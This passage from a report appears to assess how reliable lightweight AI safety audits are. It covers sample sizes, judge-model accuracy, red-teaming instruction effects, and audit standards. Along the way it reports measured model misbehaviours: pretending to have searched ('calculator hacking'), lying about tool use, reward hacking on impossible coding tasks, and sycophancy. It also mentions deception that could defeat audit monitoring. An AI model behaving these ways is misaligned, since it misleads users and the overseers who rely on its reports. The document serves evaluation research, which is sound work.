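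When the rate of forbidden content, such as harassment or extremism, changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right in 7 of 13 (54%), though 13 cases is a small sample.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product.

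Even with about 700,000 conversations, the researchers could rely on noticing a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, or about 20 cases. The rule of three gives a much lower limit of about 0.0004%, but that is for seeing a failure once, and the researchers assumed that their audit might need ten examples to recognise an unfamiliar pattern. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing at all in a simulation of 1 million.

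Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. By the rule of three, a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average.

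That is a promising result for a small team that can afford to generate and grade 100,000 replies. However, the errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as lying about using tools. WildChat contains mostly short conversations without tools, so it is a poor guide to how an agent will behave over a long task.

### One failure and no failures

A single reproducible failure proves that the system can fail in that way, no matter how the tester chose the prompt or how many other prompts the system handled correctly, but not that such failures are common. One failure in 300 random tests is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54.

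A developer who cannot reproduce a reported failure has not disproved it either. If the failure recurs in 1% of repeats, 20 attempts have only an 18% chance of reproducing it. This is why Anthropic's intermittent third bug was so hard to reproduce.

A clean result is much weaker evidence. It can rule out common failures of the kind the auditor tested for, which may be enough for someone choosing a product for a low-risk use. The product may still have rare failures, or failures that nobody thought to test for.

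Formal evaluations have the same limitation. If a model fails all ten attempts to take over a simulated network, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Expert elicitation helps without adding attempts, because it makes each one more likely to reveal an ability, but evaluators can only use it for dangers they have thought of.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that risks are not necessarily low just because red-teamers find none. Bugs often escape detection, especially when testers have limited access or resources. The report adds that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. Systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but according to the report, computer scientists cannot yet give a comparable assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific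 harmful behaviour.

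## How reliable are the results of lightweight audits?

The sample size calculations assume that the tester records every pass and failure correctly. In an automated audit, a judge model decides whether each response passes, an auditor model chooses the prompts for the target model, and a person writes the instructions for both. Changing any of these can change the result even when the target model stays the same. Gautam and colleagues, who built SimpleAudit, measured how much such choices affect its scores.

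### How SimpleAudit calculates a score

SimpleAudit compares two models using the same scenario pack, grading rules, auditor, judge, sampling settings, and number of turns and reruns. Gautam and colleagues treat this combination as one measuring instrument, so a team that replaces any part of it can't directly compare the new scores with the old ones.

The score is the average severity grade, from 0 (worst) to 4, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. For a pack of N scenarios with grades s₁ to s_N, it is 100/(4N) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N). Here is an invented example with eight scenarios:

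| | Severity grades | Total | Score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4, 4, 4, 3, 4, 2, 4, 0 | 25 | 78.1 | 1 |
| Model B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 24 | 75.0 | 0 |

Model A's score is 100 ÷ 32 × 25, or 78.1. Suppose its one critical failure was to discourage someone with chest pain from calling an ambulance, while Model B's answers were all slightly incomplete. Most hospitals would prefer Model B, but a buyer who saw only the scores would choose Model A. SimpleAudit therefore also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios with a grade of 0, which is 12.5% for Model A and 0% for Model B.

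### Three checks without an answer key

Nobody had labelled the Norwegian scenarios with correct grades, so Gautam and colleagues could not measure SimpleAudit's accuracy directly. Instead, they checked whether its scores reflect a known difference in safety, depend mainly on the target model, and stay stable over repeated runs. The targets, auditors and judges in these checks were all open-weight Qwen3.5 models of different sizes.

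For the known difference, they compared ordinary models with "abliterated" versions, altered to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. They ran each version ten times and calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the altered one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. With the two larger judges and auditors, the values ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. At the lowest value, the ordinary model scored higher in about 89 of the 100 pairs of runs.

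This is a fairly easy test, because a model that has lost its refusals differs greatly from one that still has them. A buyer usually chooses between two models that both refuse obviously harmful requests but may differ in something else, such as the quality of their medical advice.

The second check measured how much of the variation in scores came from the target, the auditor and the judge. Gautam and colleagues report a partial η² (eta squared) of 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Each figure compares the variation due to one factor with the variation that no factor explains, so the three need not add up to 1. By these figures, the target accounted for nearly three times as much variation as the auditor and over three times as much as the judge. Together, the auditor and judge accounted for about two-thirds as much variation as the target. Among the ordinary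 models alone, a comparison closer to a real purchase, the proportion was about four-fifths.

To check stability, the researchers measured how far the average of a few runs was from the average of all ten. For ordinary models, the typical gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 points with nine. The 0.9 is weak evidence of stability, because any measure would show the same proportional drop, however noisy it was. A nine-run average leaves out only one of the ten runs, so its typical gap must be one-ninth of the single-run gap, and 8.3 ÷ 9 is about 0.9.

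A more useful figure would be how much two fresh sets of ten runs differ. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a typical gap of 8.3 points for one run implies that two such sets would differ by about 4 points on a single scenario, and by less on the average of a whole pack.

All three checks used the same pack of eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law. Gautam and colleagues say they lacked the computing budget to test enough packs to measure how the choice of pack affects the results. Under their rule, a different pack makes a new instrument, so a team that writes scenarios about school meals or tax advice can't assume the checks would turn out the same way. The OECD lists *SimpleAudit* in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI but says it does not vet or endorse the tools listed there. The main evidence for SimpleAudit's reliability is still its makers' own paper.

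### An auditor can be too strong

A weak auditor misses failures because it puts too little pressure on the target, but a very strong one can make models hard to compare. When Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as the auditor, the ordinary models all received similarly low scores. In Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*, Michael Riegler, one of the tool's makers, calls this a "Goldilocks problem".

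The right auditor therefore depends on the purpose. Testers looking for the worst a model can do need the strongest auditor, while those choosing between two models need one that can produce different scores for them. A reader who doesn't know which auditor the testers used can't tell whether a low score indicates an unsafe model or a demanding test.

The choice of judge matters less when comparing models. If a strict judge takes ten points off both models' scores, the gap between them stays the same. The comparison is still biased if the judge is stricter with one model than with the other.

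### The Norwegian comparison in numbers

Gautam and colleagues compared Borealis with Gemma 3 on 36 scenarios in their demonstration for a Norwegian public agency. A positive gap in score favours Borealis, but a positive gap in critical rate means Borealis had more critical failures. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns during training.

| Size | Borealis score | Gemma 3 score | Gap in score | Gap in critical rate, all scenarios | Gap in critical rate, language scenarios |
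|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.8 | +0.8 | −2.5 points | +3.8 points |
| 4 | 27.9 | 13.7 | +14.2 | −23.9 points | −7.5 points |
| 12 | 42.3 | 35.3 | +7.0 | −4.7 points | +2.5 points |
| 27 | 43.7 | 37.6 | +6.0 | −7.5 points | +3.8 points |

At the largest size, Borealis's lead has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11 points, based on the variation between runs. The lead is probably real for these scenarios, this auditor and this judge. The largest version of Borealis still failed critically in 15.3% of cases, so its lead doesn't make it safe.

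The language scenarios resemble the invented example. At the largest size, Borealis scored 1.6 points higher than Gemma on them but had more critical failures. Simula concludes that neither model is simply "safer", since that depends on the task.

The evidence on language is thin, however. The published percentages imply eight language scenarios with ten runs each, or 80 conversations per model. Gaps of 3.8 and 2.5 points would then be differences of three and two conversations, which chance could easily explain. An agency that cared about language would need more language scenarios before choosing Gemma.

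Gautam and colleagues set out which claims such a comparison can support:

| A score can support the claim that… | What must stay the same | It does not show that… |
|---|---|---|
| One model scores higher than another | The whole instrument, including the number of reruns | The model is safe in general |
| The difference is concentrated in certain categories | The categories and the method of averaging | The audit covered every relevant danger |
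| The difference in critical rates crosses an organisation's limit | The severity scale and the definition of a critical failure | The model complies with the law or is acceptable to deploy |
| The result depends on the choice of judge | The transcripts, which the new judge grades again | Any judge's grade is the correct one |

This list is sensible, and a procurement team could copy it into a report almost unchanged. It also rules out saying that a model "passed a safety audit", which is the claim a vendor would most like to quote.

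### How accurate are judge models?

Gautam and colleagues compared their judges' grades with GPT-5's on the same transcripts. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, gave one of the two mildest grades to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had given one of the two most severe. The two larger judges did this in about 10% of those cases, and GPT-5 did it in 4% when it graded the transcripts again.

A small team with one ordinary computer would be most tempted to use the smallest judge, which would miss nearly half of the failures that matter most. The true share could be higher or lower, because GPT-5 can also be wrong and no person checked its grades.

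*SimpleAudit*, a Manifund funding request from the tool's makers, describes judge reliability as the scientifically weakest part of all lightweight evaluation tools. It proposes having people grade 500 conversations and calls it "genuinely plausible" that affordable judges will agree poorly with the human grades.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judge models with 6,642 human labels on answers from models under attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. But people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals, and the four judges were older open models. The result is a reason for caution about the "failures" an automated audit lists, since those are also answers a judge has flagged, but it is not a general error rate for judges.

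The researchers recommend correcting for false alarms by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. If a judge's rate is 30% and people confirm 60% of the answers it flagged, the corrected rate is 18%. This correction doesn't account for harmful answers the judge missed.

Newer judges have done much better. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models respect research integrity. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of three human graders in 90.8% of 997 cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 91.5% of 973. Agreement was lowest for requests with a concealed purpose. *DailySafe* (2026) tests conversations about everyday situations, and Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual checks there on 269 of 300 safety decisions.

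When failures are rare, even a judge with 90% accuracy will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations contain a real failure, and the judge is right 90% of the time about both failures and harmless answers. It will flag 18 real failures and 98 harmless conversations, so about 84% of its flags will be wrong. The judge still saves a lot of reading if a person checks the 116 flagged conversations, which takes a day or two. But reporting the share of flagged conversations, 11.6%, as the failure rate would overstate the true rate of 2% by a factor of nearly six.

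Judges are also less reliable at rating how harmful an answer is than at deciding whether it is harmful. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which covers several Indian languages, reports closer agreement between people and a judge on safe-or-unsafe decisions than on a severity scale from 1 to 5. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), one researcher and two judges rated evaluation awareness from 1 to 10 in 65 transcripts. All three agreed on the obvious cases, but a judge could be several points off on the cases in between, so the researchers averaged the two judges' scores.

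People disagree about severity too. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two judge models graded 80 samples, and the models' grades correlated with the human grades at least as well as the human grades correlated with each other. Replacing a judge model with a single human grader may therefore not make an audit's grades more reliable.

### Advice, translation and misleading agreement

The subject matter affects the consistency of judge models as well. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models about 350 requests along with an AI model's answers. Some requests concerned violence and other obvious harms, while the rest sought advice in regulated fields such as finance or asked the model to make decisions about people. The judges were more consistent on the obvious harms than on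 the other requests.

On the second group, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most answers as unsafe on the grounds that an AI model should not give such advice at all. Most of the other judges disagreed. The disagreement is partly about the standard, so a more capable judge would not necessarily resolve it. The person running the audit has to decide whether the product may give financial advice and write that decision into the grading rules.

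The researchers also translated the answers into five languages and checked whether each judge gave the same verdict every time. One judge, Command-A, was 98.7% consistent about whether the advice was safe. But it called nearly everything safe, so its verdicts would have matched almost as often by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance matches, was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If an audit report gives only the percentage of matching verdicts, readers may therefore learn very little about the judge, especially when failures are rare.

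Judges may have other biases, such as preferring longer answers or answers from their own model family. *Skewed Score* (2025) presents a statistical method for estimating these biases together with the performance of the model being judged. It demonstrates the method on simulated data, so it does not measure how biased real judges are.

### Petri's scores depend on the auditor's context

Gautam and colleagues also applied their three checks to Petri. Its score for "concerning" behaviour passed, with AUROC values of at least 0.99. Its score for unprompted bizarre behaviour did not separate the ordinary models from the altered ones at the two larger model sizes. Of Petri's 38 default dimensions, 13 never registered anything in these scenarios, and another 8 registered something in fewer than 5% of transcripts.

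An exploratory tool can have dimensions that go unused, but anyone who wants a single score has to choose which dimensions and seeds to count. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of misaligned behaviour, used 101 of Petri's 173 seeds and 8 of its 38 dimensions. That choice was reasonable for the study's question, but another team could make a different reasonable choice and get a different score.

The experiments in *Audit tools of the trade* show how much a score can change when the seed's subject and the target stay the same. They measured reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to "complete" an impossible coding task. In some audits, the auditor received a real codebase for inspiration. In others, it received transcripts of the target taking an existing reward-hacking test, along with the abstract of the paper about that test. The table shows scores from 1 to 10,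 where higher means more reward hacking. Nearly every score is an average of 20 audits.

| Auditor and target | No extra context | Codebase | Test transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

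The codebase clearly lowered the score in the two pairings with Grok as the auditor. In the other two, the scores were already too low to fall much further. The transcripts and abstract raised the score in all four pairings. In a follow-up experiment, the abstract alone produced most of this increase, so the auditor seems to have learned more from a description of the behaviour than from examples of the target's actions. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different seeds for reward hacking, the codebase still lowered the score in three of four pairings, but the transcripts no longer raised it.

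It is unclear which scores are most accurate. The codebase may have narrowed the range of tests the auditor devised, or it may have made the task more realistic, and models may cheat less when a task looks real. If realism explains the low scores, they are better estimates of behaviour in real use. If the auditor's tests were too narrow, the scores are misleadingly low.

Comparisons between models changed too. When GPT-5.6 Sol tested for sycophancy without extra context, DeepSeek scored 5.7 and Grok 3.4, a clear difference in Grok's favour. With the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok 5.0, a difference within the margin of error, so Grok no longer had a lead. Comparing models under fixed conditions avoids some of the problems with absolute scores, but the ranking may still depend on which conditions the tester chooses.

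Claude Sonnet 5 refused to grade so many transcripts that the researchers replaced it with a panel of three open models. OpenAI's system blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from running audits of harmful compliance unless the model had the codebase. A small team that looked only at the final scores could easily mistake a blocked audit for a good result. The researchers recommend trying several auditors in a pilot study first.

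### The wording of the instructions

Public exercises and automated tools both start with instructions to the tester. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works on red-teaming, 38 that used human testers and 190 that described automated methods. The instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including their length, the kind of harm they named, and whether they defined harm or gave examples. Some included no criteria for what counts as a harmful answer.

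The researchers then tested whether such differences matter. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 attacks for each version and used them on five target models. Of the 22,500 total attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. The attacking model and the judge stayed the same throughout.

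The average attack success rate was 21.7% when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. It was 15.1% with a definition of harm and 18.7% without one. By length, the rate was 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium ones and 19.2% for long ones. These differences are weaker evidence than the number of attacks suggests, because they come from only five original texts. Those texts also differed from one another in many other ways, any of which could have affected the results.

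The evidence about the kind of harm is stronger, since the researchers varied it systematically. In their statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. These changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21% respectively. An organiser's choice of topic thus mattered almost as much as which of these models testers attacked.

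Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without knowing what instructions the testers received. They suggest that organisers who can't publish the exact wording, for example because it could help attackers, describe it along the 13 dimensions. The simulations used AI attackers, so they don't show how much wording would affect volunteers. People may ignore instructions that a model follows closely, or rely on their own experience where the instructions are incomplete.

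### When can two attack success rates be compared?

A newspaper might report that testers "broke" one chatbot 65% of the time and another 40% of the time. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), comparing such rates is justified if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and measure those quantities accurately.

They explain the first condition with a medical trial, where nobody would compare the two-year survival rate on a new drug with the three-year survival rate on an old one. But in one published comparison of attack methods, researchers counted one method as successful on a request if at least one of 392 answers was harmful, while the other method got only one answer per request. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%, so the same behaviour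 would give a success rate of 98% for the first method and 1% for the second.

The requests must also represent the harm in question. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one that asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that only one of ten requests about political activities called for an answer that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, though an earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in that category. A team that borrows a free set of test questions should read them first, because a helpful answer to a harmless question is not a failure.

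The second condition can fail even when the requests and the counting rule are identical. Suppose two chatbots each give harmful answers to 50 of 100 requests, and the judge is right about 80 of the 100 answers from each. With the first chatbot, the judge catches 45 of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 15 harmless ones, so it reports that 60% are harmful. With the second, it catches 38 and wrongly flags 8, so it reports 46%. The chatbots are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both, but the first appears much worse. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target model.

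Human graders can have the same problem. For example, when students tested a shopping assistant with help from AI agents, seeing an agent's opinion may have changed the students' standard for success.

Someone who only wants to show that a failure exists can ignore all of this, because one reproducible example is enough.

### Do formal evaluations have the same weaknesses?

Defenders of lightweight audits can reply that formal evaluators use similar tools. AISI uses Petri and judge models. *Audit tools of the trade* mentions an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 that also used Petri. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), specialists had Claude Sonnet 4.6 act as both auditor and judge. Working under an agreement with the developer does not make an evaluator's judge model more accurate, so these results need the same checks as an amateur's.

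The reply is right about grades for behaviour such as sycophancy or deception, where somebody has to interpret a conversation. It is weaker for tests whose outcome a computer can verify. For example, AISI doesn't need a judge's opinion to count how many steps of a simulated network attack a model has completed. Lightweight audits can use such outcomes too, as Singapore's secret-text exercise did.

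Formal evaluators also have staff who can read transcripts and notice when the test itself has gone wrong. Expertise helps with the statistics too. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) ran 1,500 Petri audits for each of several ways of preparing training data. A less experienced team might have published the claim that its method was better than leaving the data alone, but the paper dropped this claim because the audits fell into 15 groups, with similar scores within each group, and so were not independent.

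On balance, a carefully checked audit by a small team deserves more trust than an unchecked one by an institute, if both had enough access to answer the question. Checking need not be expensive. In its funding request, the SimpleAudit team budgets about six minutes for a person to grade one conversation, at $25 an hour. At that rate, two people could each grade 100 conversations for about $500 in total.

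If the judge matched their agreed grades in 90 of the 100 conversations, its true rate of agreement would probably be between 83% and 94%. The sample has to include conversations the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because otherwise nobody would see the failures it missed.

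## When does a lightweight audit credibly complement formal evaluation?

Careful checking makes a small audit more trustworthy, but the hospital, company or regulator that receives it must still decide what to do with it. Evaluation institutes and researchers have published guidance that helps with this decision, although most of it is written for teams with more time and better access.

### What existing standards ask for

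In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) published its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network, made up of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, because the definition limits what they can claim later. It also asks them to run each test several times, save every input, output and grade, and report a margin of error. If a language model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of its grades.

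Evaluators should also record the model version, the settings, whether safeguards were on, and which company hosted the model. The host matters because two companies can run the same model and get materially different results, for example if one limits how much text the model can read at once.

NAAIMES warns against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five questions, adjusting prompts on 70–80% of the questions, and keeping the rest for the final test. A user who tries 40 wordings until one makes a chatbot fail has only explored, and would need new questions to find out how often it fails.

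The guidance excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it doesn't formally apply to most lightweight audits. NAAIMES also leaves open which steps a team with little money should prioritize. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute addresses this question by advising evaluators to work out which decision the results will inform, then use lightweight testing to see whether there is reason to investigate further.

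In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company can support. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main access | Estimated cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety classifiers on or off, and some non-public information | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation to reveal |
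| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view inside key systems, internal records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of evading checks |

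A lightweight audit of a public chatbot falls below the lowest level, because the tester has only public information and cannot switch off the classifiers. Several of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from demand for deeper audits. But they are frank about the limits of AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers and found little agreement about what red-teaming should involve. They wrote a list of questions for organisers. Before an exercise, organisers should be able to say which version they are testing, which threat concerns them, what counts as success and who is on the team. During it, they should know what time, access, instructions and tools the testers have. Afterwards, they should say who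 will see the results, what they are withholding and why, what the exercise cost, and who will fix the problems.

In all six exercises, red-teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But crowds with limited time tended to concentrate on harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Feffer and colleagues therefore want reports to name the significant risks that testers knowingly left out. They warn that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

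Later work suggests these problems persisted. After Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) still described many open questions about how to red-team. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls red-teaming only a small part of the tools that AI safety needs.

A small team can meet most of these demands for planning, record-keeping and disclosure, because they require care more than money. It can also repeat its tests and have people check the grades, though on a modest scale. It cannot get access to unreleased models or internal documents, and it may not know exactly which version of a model it tested.

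### Eight criteria for a credible lightweight audit

The following criteria are this report's own synthesis, and no standards body has adopted them as a set. They draw on the demands a small team can meet and on lessons from the studies of lightweight tools and public exercises.

1. The claim fits the access. A test of a public chatbot supports claims about the product, not about the unfiltered model. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a suitably limited AAL-1 conclusion, which says that a three-week evaluation through an API found no evidence of a particular danger. A small team could write, "In 60 conversations with the free app in March, we saw no invented refund policies."

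2. The tester records the model version, settings and date. If a consumer app doesn't show the version, the tester can record the product, the type of account and the time. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) adds that memory of earlier conversations may influence a system, so the tester should note whether memory was on. In an automated audit, the record should include any background material the auditor model received, because this changed the scores in *Audit tools of the trade*. The date matters because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

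3. Others can rerun the test. They need the exact messages in order, the grading rules and the full transcripts. Gautam and colleagues go further with SimpleAudit and publish the code, fixed settings, scenarios and raw outputs behind their results. A second tester should compare failure rates, not individual answers, because a model's answers can vary even when its randomness setting is at zero.

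4. The tester states the number and range of tests, including the clean ones. A failure rate has no meaning without the total, and readers also need to know which risks nobody tested. Canada's AI Safety Institute gives an example of the margin of error in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%.

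5. Someone has checked the grading. Users can't assume that a tool's makers have done this. CSET found no discussion of how reliable AI graders are in the documentation of the tools it surveyed. Feffer and colleagues distinguish harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, from those they agree are unacceptable, such as leaking private data. For harms such as hate speech, the audit should publish the standard its graders used.

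6. The tester discloses any interests. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, and Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties. A lightweight auditor might work for a competitor, be suing the developer or earn money from views. These interests don't refute a failure that anyone can reproduce, but they do matter when readers have to trust the tester's choice of what to test and publish.

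7. The audit covers people, languages, settings or lengths of use that formal testing did not. This is what allows a small audit to add something to a much larger one. NAAIMES acknowledges that automated evaluation can favour whatever is easy for a machine to score. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends testing through the same access as users have, with different kinds of users and different ways of asking. Formal evaluators don't publish everything they test, so an outsider can often show only that an audit goes beyond the published work.

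8. The audit is safe to run and to publish. In its guide for beginners, the publication Indicator tells testers not to create illegal material or cause real harm, and to limit who can see what they produce. For example, someone who suspects that an image tool can undress people should never test it on a picture of an identifiable person. ISED advises evaluators not to publish anything that would help someone misuse a model. If this conflicts with letting others rerun a test, safety should come first.

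Any audit must be safe. Testers can nearly always narrow a claim to fit the access they have. Most of the other criteria affect how much weight a finding deserves, while wider coverage determines how much the finding adds to formal testing.

### Four cases

The cases below are invented.

| Criterion | Viral screenshot | Consumer group's 50 profiles | Agency's comparison | Biological advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
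| Claim fits access | Only as a claim about one answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Version, settings and date | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Others can rerun it | No | Yes | Yes | Only specialists should |
| Number and range of tests | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grading checked | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interests disclosed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the referral |
| New coverage | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
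| Safe to run and publish | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verdict | A lead to replicate | A finding to act on | Evidence for a relative claim | A private referral |

A screenshot widely shared on social media shows a chatbot telling someone who missed yesterday's heart medication to take a double dose today. The screenshot doesn't show the start of the conversation, so the user may have asked the chatbot to play a role or given it unusual instructions. Someone could also have edited the image. More shares don't strengthen the evidence, because they all copy the same conversation. It would be much stronger if several users independently reported similar answers.

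A screenshot of a chatbot recommending a double dose of medicine is a good lead because the possible harm is serious and the claim is easy to check. A journalist could turn off the chatbot's memory, ask the question in 30 new conversations with ordinary variations in wording, save the transcripts and have a pharmacist read them. If three answers recommend a double dose, the journalist has a finding. If none do, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, and the screenshot could still be genuine.

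In the second case, a consumer group tests a bank's chatbot with 50 invented customers who have fallen behind on their bills. Ten customers use each of five languages, and their ages and incomes vary. Testers play each customer for 20 messages and never apply for a loan. Two debt advisers grade the transcripts separately and agree that in nine conversations the chatbot recommended an expensive loan without mentioning free debt advice.

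The 18% failure rate, with a confidence interval from about 10% to 31%, applies only to customers like the ones the group invented. The bank should still act on this finding, because it doesn't need to know the rate among its real customers before it fixes the chatbot.

The group should be more careful about comparing languages. Suppose four of the nine failures occurred in Polish. If language made no difference, a language chosen in advance would have at least four of the failures about 7% of the time, but at least one of the five languages would have that many about a third of the time. The group should therefore run more conversations in all five languages before accusing the bank of treating Polish speakers worse. This is a practical reason to decide what to measure before starting, as NAAIMES recommends.

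In the third case, a small housing agency asks two chatbots the same 200 questions from tenants. Staff grade the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them, and a second person checks a sample. Chatbot A gives 150 acceptable answers and Chatbot B gives 168.

| | B acceptable | B unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A acceptable | 138 | 12 |
| A unacceptable | 30 | 20 |

The two chatbots got the same grade on 158 questions, so those questions don't show which is better. Of the other 42, B alone gave an acceptable answer to 30 and A alone to 12. If the chatbots were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The agency can therefore claim that B gives acceptable answers to questions like these more often than A does.

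A smaller audit might not support that claim. ISED considers two models that score 83 and 87 out of 100, and notes that the second may not be better. If the models answered separate sets of questions, the true difference could range from 6 points in favour of the first to 14 in favour of the second. The same four-point gap would exceed its margin of error only with about 600 questions per model.

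Even a clear lead doesn't make Chatbot B ready for tenants. Suppose two of its unacceptable answers wrongly told people facing eviction that they had no right to appeal. The Singapore AI Safety Institute distinguishes comparative thresholds, such as doing better than a similar system, from failures that are unacceptable regardless of overall performance. The agency can prefer B but should not deploy it until the supplier fixes this fault and the agency retests the chatbot. It would also need new test questions before using B for benefits advice, since Gautam and colleagues treat a new set of scenarios as a new measuring instrument.

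In the last case, a student asks a chatbot about microbes for a school project and believes the answer contains instructions for something dangerous. The student can't tell whether the answer is dangerous, wrong or already in standard textbooks. NAAIMES leaves such assessments out of its guidance because they require specialist expertise.

The student should not ask further questions to see how much the chatbot will reveal, or post the answer online for other people's opinions. Asking another chatbot is also a bad idea, because it would give sensitive material to another company and might not produce a judgement. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 audit transcripts, mostly about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. A small team that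 relied on Opus 5 alone could be left without grades for the transcripts it most needed to assess.

A private referral to the developer or a government institute avoids these problems. ISED likewise recommends sending sensitive findings securely to bodies with an established role in safety. The student should save the conversation, note the product and date, and let specialists decide whether to rerun it. Many such reports will probably be false alarms, but a specialist can check one quickly, and nobody can reliably withdraw dangerous instructions once they are public.

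### Would a high bar silence users?

Demanding criteria could exclude the people whose experience matters most. Someone who speaks only Khmer and uses a free app on an old phone probably can't run 50 conversations, record the settings and recruit two graders. A developer could also use the criteria to dismiss embarrassing complaints as poorly documented. Many of the first complaints about the sycophantic GPT-4o update would have failed most of the eight criteria, even though users were right that something was wrong.

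It is best to grade the evidence from a lightweight audit rather than reject it. A report that meets few of the criteria can still be a lead for someone with the resources to run the missing tests. The severity of the possible harm should also count. A single report that a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user deserves an immediate check, while one about a rude answer can wait until there are others like it.

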